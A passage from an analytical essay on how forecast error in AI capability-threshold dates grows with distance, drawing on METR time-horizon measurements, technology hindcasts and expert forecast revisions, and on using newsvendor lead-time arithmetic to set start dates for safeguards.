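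A forecaster can also revise too much. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the crossing will come within a year, and updates that probability until the year ends. Foster and Stine show that the squared changes in a good forecaster's probability add up, on average, to the starting probability times one minus that probability, which here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who moves from 30% to 60% or back after each of five model releases already has a total of 0.45, and is probably overreacting to individual models.

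These checks need many forecasts. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) prove in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that a series of probability forecasts is well calibrated exactly when the series, with the outcome added at the end, is a martingale. They also point out that nobody can judge the calibration of a single forecast from a single outcome. Each capability threshold has only one crossing date, so a planner has to judge forecasters by their record across many benchmarks and thresholds. The forecast revisions for these are probably correlated.

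### The error floor

Re-forecasting helps only if new measurements give more information about the distance to the threshold. METR's February 2026 measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 gave rather little. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The interval was so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. To find a model's limit, it needs tasks that the model fails. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about eight or 20 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

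For a planner with a threshold of one month of work (167 hours), this uncertainty about the present was as serious as uncertainty about the future. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach the threshold in about five months if the true horizon were 66 hours, and in 18 months if it were 5.3 hours. A safeguard that takes 12 months to build, started immediately, would be seven months late in the first case and six months early in the second. A trend fitted to many models is less affected by one bad measurement, but every strong model runs into the same ceiling.

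METR has since raised the ceiling with a November update that added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such extensions are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR staff member, estimated that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. Building tasks also takes time, so models may master a new suite before it is finished.

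Hours on a new suite may also not mean the same as hours on the old one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on two versions of its suite. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). If that is right, a doubling time of seven months on the old suite becomes 5.8 months on the new one, even though the models are the same.

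Seven models are too few to settle the matter, since Costa estimated that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) offers some reassurance about the long-run trend. It used new measurements where available and old ones for the earliest models, and the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The difference matters more to a forecaster who relies on the last two or three years.

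Costa also found that explanations of the trend are hard to test with public data. Of the 62 AI systems in the audit, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate. Forecasters therefore have very little data for judging whether slower growth in computing power would slow the growth in time horizons.

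Most of the evidence also comes from METR, which supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73%). More measurements from METR average out independent errors, but not errors that all of them share. For example, Nguyen and Fithian note that METR used an expert's value in place of a measured human time for 29% of its 228 tasks. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring a crossing forward by one to two months at the recent rate. Costa chose the systems for the audit and did not try to list every release, so the audit's percentages describe only that sample.

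Even perfect measurements would leave some error, because ability rises in steps. Lee points out that Opus 4.6 had about twice the estimated time horizon of the previous leader, which had come out only two months earlier. Even at the recent rate, two months should bring a little over half a doubling. Models may therefore cross a threshold later than the trend line does, if the next model isn't out yet, or earlier, if one model makes a large jump.

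Some of those models are not public. A developer can test its own unreleased models, but the hospital network cannot, and an attacker with early access would not wait for the release. Public measurements are also incomplete. After its update of May 8, 2026, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. Access to internal data only partly solves this problem. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

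Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do, a problem known as incomplete *elicitation*. A better scaffold or a larger budget might let the same model finish longer tasks, in which case it may have crossed the threshold months before anyone measured it. Unreleased models and incomplete elicitation both make the crossing look later than it is, so the assumption of symmetric errors fails here. A planner who relies on public measurements should move the forecast date earlier as well as widen the range around it.

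The threshold itself may be vague. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to rule this out, so the company surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said the model had not yet reached the threshold. Forecasters must decide what time horizon such a threshold corresponds to before they can extrapolate a trend to it.

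A threshold in hours can be ambiguous too. Cotra argues that most very long projects are collections of shorter tasks, so a team of AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, but if it did, AI would manage a 2,000-hour project, about a year's work, 4.6 doublings sooner than expected from its time horizon. At the recent doubling rate, that is 17 months, which is longer than the lead time of many safeguards.

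### Does uncertainty always narrow?

Software managers have argued about a similar question for years. *Software Engineering Economics* (Boehm, 1981) charted how cost estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of four at the start of a project, with the range narrowing at each stage until delivery. The chart became known as the *cone of uncertainty*, and many managers took it to mean that estimates improve automatically as work proceeds.

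In *Schedule Estimation and Uncertainty Surrounding the Cone of Uncertainty*, Little (2006) tested this against the records of Landmark Graphics, a software company. Uncertainty relative to the time remaining stayed about the same throughout a project. Eveleens and Verhoef (2009) replied in *Quantifying IT Forecast Quality* that the shape depends on what the forecasters are trying to do. If managers use estimates as targets, or skew them for political reasons, the resulting bias can hide any cone. The law of total variance likewise applies only to forecasters whose stated uncertainty is honest and accurate.

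Little's finding is less discouraging than it sounds, because a planner has fewer months to cover as the estimate shrinks, even if the relative uncertainty stays the same. Suppose the true time remaining is always between half and twice the estimate. When the estimate is 12 months, the range runs from six to 24 months, a width of 18 months. When the estimate is three months, the range runs from one and a half to six months, a width of four and a half.

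The random walk gives a similar result. In the first table, the typical date error without measurement error falls from 7.7 months to 3.7 as the crossing gets closer. As a share of the remaining time, however, it rises from 21% to 31%, or from 23% to 43% with measurement error included. A safeguard with a short lead time therefore needs a smaller margin in months, but a larger one in proportion to the forecast distance.

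## What the record of AI and technology forecasts shows

The largest test of how forecast error grows with distance comes from technologies other than AI. Only a handful of AI forecasts are old enough to check, and most of those were made a year or two ahead.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with yearly cost records for 66 products from the chemical, energy, hardware, genomics, consumer goods and food industries. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen steadily enough to rule out chance at the 10% level. For each product, they started at the first year with six years of past costs, estimated the rate of improvement from those costs alone, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. They repeated this for each following year, always using only the latest six years of costs. This produced 8,212 forecasts, and they used the 6,391 that were for no more than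 20 years ahead in their tests.

These forecasts are far from independent. A forecast made in 1970 for 1980 shares nine of its ten years with one made in 1971 for 1981. Long records also count for more, because the number of possible forecasts grows with roughly the square of the record's length. The 79-year record for American milk supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond checked that weighting every technology equally did not change the results qualitatively. To account for the overlap, they also repeated the whole exercise many times on simulated cost histories with known drift and noise, and recorded how much the average error varied by chance.

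The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, from one to 20 years ahead. For forecasts based on only five yearly changes, the simple version of the formula gives a typical error of 1.5 yearly shocks at one year, 4.5 at five years and 14 at 20. The actual squared errors were about double what this version predicts, well beyond what chance produced in the simulations. A carry-over of 0.63 accounted for the excess at nearly every distance.

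The evidence for that figure is weaker than the evidence for the growth with distance. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors. When they estimated the carry-over from each technology's own record and averaged the results, they got 0.25, which is inconsistent with the simulations. The records are too short to show which value is right, and 0.63 may partly reflect things the model leaves out, such as changes in trend.

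When Farmer and Lafond increased the number of yearly changes used for each forecast from four to 16, the errors fell by about as much as they would if each technology's underlying rate never changed. They concluded that forecasters should use the longest record available. That advice is harder to follow for AI, because the trend has already changed once and the older data come from a slower period.

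Over long periods, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although this bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. The bias may be larger for someone forecasting in real time, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 products that had not clearly improved. One was nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the start of the nuclear industry could not have known to leave it out. For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

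AI also improves faster than anything in the sample. The fastest of the 53 technologies was DNA sequencing, where the natural logarithm of cost fell by 0.84 a year. On the same scale, a task time horizon that doubles every seven months rises by 1.2 a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months rises by 2.3. The hindcasts are good evidence that forecast error grows regularly with distance, but using them to estimate the size of errors in AI forecasts is extrapolation.

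### Forecasts of AI progress a year ahead

The closest equivalent for AI is a single hindcast by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale, using the method behind Epoch AI's index. They then extended the trend in leading models as of the start of September 2024. This projection slightly underestimated progress over the next year.

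Ho and colleagues chose that date to make the test hard. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month, and every later model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The forecast's error was small under those conditions, but this offers limited reassurance because the forecast covered only one year.

The same change of pace would cause a larger date error for a more distant threshold. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one break and found that capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. A forecaster who kept using the old rate would expect a threshold six months away to take a year, an error of six months, and one 18 months away to take three years, an error of 18 months. The contrast is sharper on Epoch AI's current index, where the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024 and models without reasoning have risen only six.

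Ho and colleagues also tested how soon a forecaster could notice such a break. In simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, their method detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations that had no speed-up. On the real data it found a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below the factor of two that they had set for a detection, so it would have missed the clearest break in the record.

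Earlier AI forecasts mostly predicted scores on particular benchmarks. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, predicted scores from the computing power used in training, and found averages over many tasks easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Scores tend to follow an S-curve, and Owen noted that forecasting is especially hard before the steep part begins. This approach has become difficult to use because models now get close to the maximum score on many benchmarks within a year or two, which leaves little room for long forecasts, and because developers often keep their training compute secret.

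*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Forecasters in an AI Digest survey expected 88% (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*). The best score at the end of 2025 was 81% (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*).

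Both forecasts were too high, even though AI progress as a whole was fast that year. One likely reason is that the last few problems on a benchmark are often the hardest, and some contain mistakes that make them impossible to solve. Forecasts can therefore be too optimistic about test scores while being too cautious about the underlying ability.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reports that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace had continued, an event forecast for one year ahead would have come about six months late, and one forecast for two years ahead about 13 months late.

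The grade depended on which version of the forecast the project used. METR's time horizon at 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the project's published graph, which contained an error.

Longer forecasts of AI come mainly from surveys of experts. Nobody can score those yet, but their revisions give some idea of the error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, describes two large surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. The median date by which machines would outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Unless later surveys reverse those changes, the first survey was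 wrong by at least that much. Part of the movement may be noise, since rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

### Successive forecasts of one-month tasks

A planner would learn most from following forecasts of a single threshold as it approaches. The best available series of such forecasts is for when AI can do one-month software tasks (a task time horizon of 167 hours).

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put this date in late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. They calculated the interval by repeatedly varying the tasks, runs, models, human times and fitting choices. They also extended the faster trend among models from 2024 and early 2025, which put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028. They were much less confident in this forecast because it was based on only six models. A later version of the paper gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

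METR's later measurements twice imply a date of September 2027 for one-month tasks. In January 2026 the leading measured model was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 5.3 hours, and the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. One-month tasks were five doublings away, counting from the model's release in late November 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

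| Forecast | Leading horizon | Doubling time | Date for one-month tasks | Forecast distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, long trend | 59 minutes | 212 days | Late 2029 | More than 4.5 years |
| March 2025, recent models only | 59 minutes | About 4 months | 2027 or early 2028 | 2 to 3 years |
| January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 131 days | September 2027 | 19 months |
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 3.6 months | September 2027 | 9.5 months |

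The last two rows are simple arithmetic from METR's figures, not forecasts that METR published.

If September 2027 turns out to be right, the forecast from the long trend was about two years too late, and its 80% interval missed by more than a year. Kwa and colleagues had warned that real forecasts would have larger errors, because the interval assumed that the trend would not change. They had no good way to include the risk of a change, but they described a likely cause: once time horizons reached tens of hours, they expected AI to automate a substantial amount of AI research, which would speed up progress. Public models reached 27 hours in November 2026, the same month that METR reported that AI was probably accelerating research at Anthropic.

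The hindcasts on other technologies would have suggested a wider interval than METR's. Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster tended to have larger shocks. If AI fits that pattern, a seven-month doubling time implies that shocks alone would produce a typical date error of about 20 months for a forecast 4.7 years ahead. The 80% interval would then be a little over four years wide, about twice the width of METR's, and September 2027 would fall at its edge. This comparison is rough because AI has improved faster than any of the technologies behind the pattern.

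The faster trend has done much better so far. The horizon rose from 59 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months, which is one doubling every 4.2 months. But in March 2025 a planner had no strong reason to prefer the faster trend, and the choice between the two trends mattered more than anything else in the forecast. Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with o1, which had a 39-minute horizon. The long trend put one-month tasks 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by another 4.8 years.

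The last two rows give the same forecast date because two changes cancelled out, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the January trend had held exactly, the leading horizon would have reached about 36 hours by late November 2026. METR measured 27 hours, which on its own would have moved the forecast crossing nearly two months later. The shorter doubling time moved it earlier by the same amount.

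METR also changed its tasks. In January it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and in November it added longer ones, so the hours in the last two rows may not be comparable. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have grown tenfold in a year, from 5.3 hours to about 53, but METR measured about half that. Growth may have been slower for part of the year, or the new suite may give a lower figure for the same ability. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3 either way, would also move the September date by more than four months.

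### How two sets of forecasters changed their minds

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's leading time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40.

Seven weeks later, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, already half of the year-end forecast. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, and moved a large game to a new platform. Each job would have taken a person weeks or months, though all had unusually precise specifications.

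The evidence so far suggests that Cotra's March revision overshot. If the 27 hours that METR reported in November keep growing at the recent rate, the leading public model will reach about 35 hours by the end of December. That is within the January range and about a third of the March guess. On that projection, the January median was about half a doubling too low and the March guess was one and a half doublings too high.

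The changed task suite makes this verdict less certain. Cotra was forecasting performance on tasks like those in the old suite, and doubted that METR could write enough hard tasks to measure it. On the old scale, tenfold growth from Opus 4.5 would put the horizon at about 68 hours by the end of December, less than one doubling short of 100. Developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

The March guess relied heavily on one uncertain measurement. Getting from 12 hours in February to 100 in December required a doubling every 3.3 months, slightly faster than the rate METR later reported. A different result on a single task could have lowered the February estimate to eight hours, and the same growth would then have led to 67 hours. Cotra knew that the measurement was noisy, and was right that progress had sped up. But a forecaster who uses one surprising model to raise both the starting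 point and the growth rate risks counting the same luck twice.

The AI Futures Project made a larger revision in November to its forecast for the *superhuman AI researcher*, the point at which a company would rather depend entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

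The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution was a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. The new estimate was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the same group had found to be ahead of actual progress on most measures in 2025.

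When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the forecaster has to consider that the model may be wrong, as well as what it predicts next. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Meanwhile, they kept the model and discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. The forecast therefore came from a small and unusual fraction of the model's simulated futures, which nobody had much reason to check before.

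Lifland and colleagues compared the result with simpler methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's *research taste*, its judgement about which research to do, gave July or September 2027. Extending developers' own reports of how much AI helps their staff gave mid-2028. The dates became later when they also required the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. The central dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028, a spread of about 16 months for an event that is only three months away by some of the methods.

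All of these dates are sensitive to METR's estimate for one company, and that estimate has a wide range. Lifland and colleagues describe their analysis as preliminary and published it quickly because they thought the matter urgent. It is a reasonable warning that the crossing could come very soon, but it is too early to say whether the revision was the right size.

### Do benchmark trends overstate real work?

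Many of these forecasts depend on METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost the graph, and that the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. If the time horizon overstates what AI can do in practice, all the forecasts built on it are wrong in the same direction.

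*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that METR's trend implies with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the implied task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts.

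If the gap between METR's tasks and real work stays at a factor of 33, it would act like a fixed measurement error, and at the recent rate of progress AI would reach a given level on real work about 18 months after reaching it on METR's tasks. If the gap widens, it would add an error to forecast dates that grows the further ahead a planner looks.

METR's early results account for some of the gap. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from METR's software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take skilled people who are new to the project. If OpenAI and Google use the times of their own staff instead, we should expect a large difference.

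Evidence on whether the gap widens is more limited. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, which suggests a fairly constant gap up to early 2025. Naam's figures are more recent and come from real work, but the comparison of growth covers only about four months and uses time horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index, not measured directly. Ho and colleagues found that their version of the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, but they tested this on much weaker models.

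Other recent tests support Naam's broader point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of its employees. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of these evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

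A plausible explanation is that developers rely on reinforcement learning, which is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to appear. That would make the time horizon a better guide to some dangerous abilities than to others. Attacks on software resemble METR's tasks quite closely, because it is easy to check whether a program has broken into a computer. The hospital network in the earlier example should probably assume that AI's hacking ability will keep pace with the benchmark trend. A developer worried about biological weapons has more reason to expect progress to lag behind the trend, because much of that work happens in a laboratory and gives slow, unclear feedback.

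### How much the AI record can settle

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the outcome about four times in five. It takes roughly 30 independent results to distinguish this forecaster from one whose intervals contain the outcome only three times in five. METR's forecast of one-month tasks will provide one such result, probably in 2027.

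The available results are closely related. Ho and colleagues' hindcast, METR's long trend and Cotra's starting point in January all relied on growth rates from before or around the arrival of reasoning models, so their underestimates of progress largely reflect the same surprise. A planner can conclude that such surprises happen and can move a crossing date by years, but cannot tell from one example how often they happen.

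Some AI forecasts have also predicted too much progress. The forecasts of SWE-bench scores were too high, progress in 2025 fell behind *AI 2027*, and Cotra's revised guess looks too high. Correcting every forecast in the same direction would have improved some forecasts and made others worse. For example, a forecaster who learned from the March 2025 forecast to expect faster progress would have improved on Cotra's January forecast but made the March revision worse.

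The record contains the least evidence about long-range forecasts, where planners of safeguards that take a long time to develop need it most. A forecast that Ho and colleagues made in late 2025 will help. They extended their trend three years, to October 2028, and expected a task time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval accounts only for uncertainty about the past growth rate, so a result outside it would not be very surprising.

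## Turning an error curve into a start date

Planners have to choose when to begin work on safeguards before a better record of long-range AI forecasts exists. They need an estimate of how the error in forecast dates grows with distance, and they must decide how much risk of being late they will accept.

### How much risk to accept

Let h be the loss from having the safeguard ready one month early, and p the loss from having it ready one month late. Suppose the planner considers moving the ready date one month later. If models have not crossed the threshold by the original date, the delay avoids a loss of h, because the safeguard sits unused for one month less. If they have, the delay adds a loss of p. Let q be the probability that models cross the threshold before the original date. On average, the delay avoids a loss of h(1 − q) and adds a loss of pq.

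When q is small the saving is larger, so the planner should keep moving the date back until the two are equal:

pq = h(1 − q), which gives q = h/(h + p)

This value of q is the *critical ratio*, the accepted probability that models cross the threshold before the safeguard is ready. If a month of exposure is nine times as costly as a month of idleness, p = 9h and the critical ratio is 10%. (Strictly, the step should be much shorter than a month, because q changes along the way.)

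Economists know this as the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller decides each morning how many copies to buy. Each unsold copy is a small loss and each missing copy is a lost sale, and the best number to buy depends on the ratio between those losses. Francis Edgeworth solved a version in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals. Textbooks usually express the answer as the chance of having enough, p/(h + p), which here is 90%.

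Factories face the same problem, except that they choose an amount of time instead of a number of newspapers. *Setting Planned Leadtimes in Serial Production Systems with Tardiness Costs* (Yano, 1987) looks for planned lead times that minimise the combined cost of holding stock and finishing late when each stage of production takes an unpredictable time. With only one stage, this is a newsvendor problem, as *On multi-stage production/inventory systems under stochastic demand* (Zijm and Van Houtum, 1994) points out. The spare time a factory allows is called its *safety lead time*, and it corresponds to a planner's margin. A factory has a fixed due date and an uncertain production time, while a safeguard planner with a known lead time has an uncertain due date. The arithmetic is the same because only the gap between the finish date and the due date matters.

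Gong, de Kok and Ding (1994), in *Optimal Leadtimes Planning in a Serial Production System*, write that factories normally plan with a percentile of the total production time. A planner with a 10% critical ratio does the same with the crossing date. They object that this ignores how holding costs rise from one stage to the next. Holding a half-built safeguard may likewise cost much less than holding a finished one.

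The formula also assumes that every month of exposure does the same harm. A thief needs to steal a model's weights only once, so most of the damage could come in the first few weeks. If being late causes a fixed loss P, however long the delay, the best ready date is when the chance of a crossing in the next month, given that none has happened yet, reaches h/P. For a crossing 36 months away in the example below, a P equal to 49 months of idleness gives the same ready date as p = 9h.

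### A worked example

Suppose that at a forecast distance of τ months the typical date error, in months, is

σ(τ) = √(τ + τ²/24)

This has the same form as the error formula in *How predictable is technological progress?*, for a forecaster who estimates the growth rate from the last 24 monthly changes. It assumes that a typical monthly shock is as large as an average month's progress. This roughly matches the noise in the earlier example, where the time horizon doubled every seven months and a typical yearly shock was half a doubling.

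Shocks alone produce an error of 3.5 months for a crossing a year away, which is small by the standards of other technologies. The equivalent error for transistors is about six months. The curve leaves out measurement error and trend-shape error, so its margins are somewhat low.

The planner accepts a 10% risk of being late. In a normal distribution, a tenth of outcomes fall more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so z = 1.28 and the margin is zσ(τ):

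| Forecast distance | Typical date error | Margin for 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 9.5 months | 12.1 months |
| 24 months | 6.9 months | 8.9 months |
| 18 months | 5.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 12 months | 4.2 months | 5.4 months |

The lead time is 12 months and the forecast crossing is 36 months away. A planner who has to fix the start date now, perhaps because the budget allows no later change, needs the 12.1-month margin. Work then starts 24.1 months before the expected crossing, just before month 12.

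A planner who can re-forecast doesn't have to commit yet. When the crossing is 24 months away, the lead time and margin together come to 20.9 months, so there are still about three months to spare. At 18 months they come to 19.2, and the planner has waited too long. The moment to begin is when the forecast distance equals the lead time plus the margin for that distance:

τ = L + zσ(τ)

Squaring gives a quadratic equation, and for a 12-month lead time the solution is about 19.7 months. A planner who re-forecasts continuously can therefore start 4.4 months closer to the expected crossing at the same 10% risk.

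Work begins 19.7 months before the currently forecast crossing. If the forecast never moves, that is month 16. If new data move the forecast crossing earlier, work may begin sooner than under the fixed plan, and much of the benefit of re-forecasting comes from those cases. The risk of being late stays at 10% only if the forecasts are well calibrated and change in small steps. A surprising model could raise that risk from 5% to 30% overnight, and the planner would then have no better option than to begin with a 30% risk.

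### Why longer lead times need larger margins

The same equation gives start dates for other lead times:

| Lead time | Start before expected crossing | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 12 months | 19.7 months | 7.7 months |
| 24 months | 36.2 months | 12.2 months |

Work on a slower safeguard has to start from a more distant forecast, and adding a margin for error increases that distance. For a 12-month lead time, the forecast error at 12 months requires a margin of 5.4 months. Adding that margin moves the start to 17.4 months before the crossing, where the error requires a margin of 7.0 months. That moves the start to 19.0 months before the crossing, where the required margin is 7.5 months. The increases get smaller each time, and the margin settles at 7.7 months.

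Because of the same feedback, cutting the lead time from 12 months to six lets the planner start 8.5 months later rather than six. Glock, Rekik and Ries study this effect in a newsvendor model where a retailer and a manufacturer can both shorten the delivery time. Faster delivery lets the retailer order closer to the selling season, when it knows more about what customers want.

The start date also depends on the relative costs of being late and early, which planners can usually only guess. For a 12-month lead time:

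| Cost of a late month | Critical ratio | Start if fixed at distance 36 | Start with continuous re-forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an early month | 50% | 12.0 months before | 12.0 months before |
| 3 times | 25% | 18.4 months before | 15.4 months before |
| 9 times | 10% | 24.1 months before | 19.7 months before |
| 19 times | 5% | 27.6 months before | 23.1 months before |
| 99 times | 1% | 34.1 months before | 32.2 months before |

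Misjudging the harm from exposure by a factor of two moves the start date by about three months, which is tolerable given how uncertain the crossing date is. The disagreement that matters is whether being a month late is ten times or a hundred times worse than being a month early. A planner who accepts only a 1% risk of being late has to begin almost at once, so re-forecasting gains less than two months.

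Errors that don't depend on distance move the start date less than they would if standard deviations added, because variances add instead. A measurement error of half a doubling, or 3.5 months at the older rate of progress, moves the start of a 12-month safeguard project from 19.7 months before the crossing to 21.3. The effect is proportionally larger for short projects. For a three-month safeguard, the start moves from 6.8 months before the crossing to 9.5.

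An uncertain building time works the same way. If the project typically finishes three months early or late, the start moves to 20.9 months before the crossing. If it always takes three months longer than planned, the start moves even earlier, to 23.8 months, because the overrun adds to the lead time.

A safeguard may also have several parts that all have to be finished. *Generalized newsboy model to compute the optimal planned lead times* (2002) covers a similar problem in manufacturing, where a factory needs every component before it can assemble a product. If a safeguard has three parts, and each has an independent 10% chance of overrunning its allotted time, the whole safeguard has a 27% chance of being late. Reducing that to 10% requires cutting the risk for each part to about 3.5%. This applies only to delays in building. An early crossing affects all the parts at once, so dividing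 a safeguard into parts does not multiply that risk.

### When the error is a fixed fraction of the distance

At long distances the τ²/24 term dominates the worked example, and the error approaches a constant share of the distance, about 20%. Other forecasts may have a constant share throughout, as Little found for software projects. If the typical error is a fraction f of the distance, the equation for the start becomes τ = L + zfτ, and solving for τ gives

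τ = L/(1 − zf)

Each month of distance adds zf months to the margin and leaves only 1 − zf months for building. With f = 0.3 and a 10% risk, the planner gets about 0.62 months of building time for every month they look ahead. For a 1% risk, z rises to about 2.33. A 12-month safeguard then has these start dates:

| Error as a share of distance (f) | Accepted risk | zf | Start before expected crossing |
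|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.38 | 19.5 months |
| 0.3 | 1% | 0.70 | About 40 months |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.64 | 33.3 months |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.16 | No start date is early enough |

Once zf reaches 1, the margin grows at least as fast as the distance, so starting earlier never helps. With the values in the last row, a planner looking ten years ahead needs a margin of 11.6 years.

That last result depends on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation here because its lower tail extends into the past. When the typical error is half the distance, today is two standard deviations before the expected crossing. The normal curve then gives a 2.3% chance that the crossing has already happened, however distant the forecast date is. No plan can reduce the risk to 1% if the calculation includes that 2.3%.

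A planner who knows that no model has crossed the threshold should use a distribution that covers only future dates. One option is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed. If f is the standard deviation of that logarithm, work should start when the median wait τ equals L × e^(zf), which is always finite. This changes the last row of the table to 38 months and the 40-month entry above it to 24. For f = 0.3 at 10% risk, the lognormal gives 17.6 months and the normal gives 19.5, so the normal curve is good enough for moderate errors and moderate risks.

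Sometimes, though, a model really may have crossed the threshold already, because testers don't always bring out everything a model can do. If there is a 2% chance of that, no start date can give 99% confidence that safeguards will be ready before the crossing.

The normal curve can also make a plan look too safe. In Farmer and Lafond's model, forecast errors follow Student's t-distribution because the forecaster has to estimate the volatility too. With 24 changes on record, this only raises the multiplier at 10% risk from 1.28 to 1.32. With five changes, the multiplier is 1.53 at 10% risk, and at 1% risk it is 3.75 instead of 2.33. A planner with five changes on record who wants 99% confidence therefore needs a margin about 60% larger than the normal curve gives.

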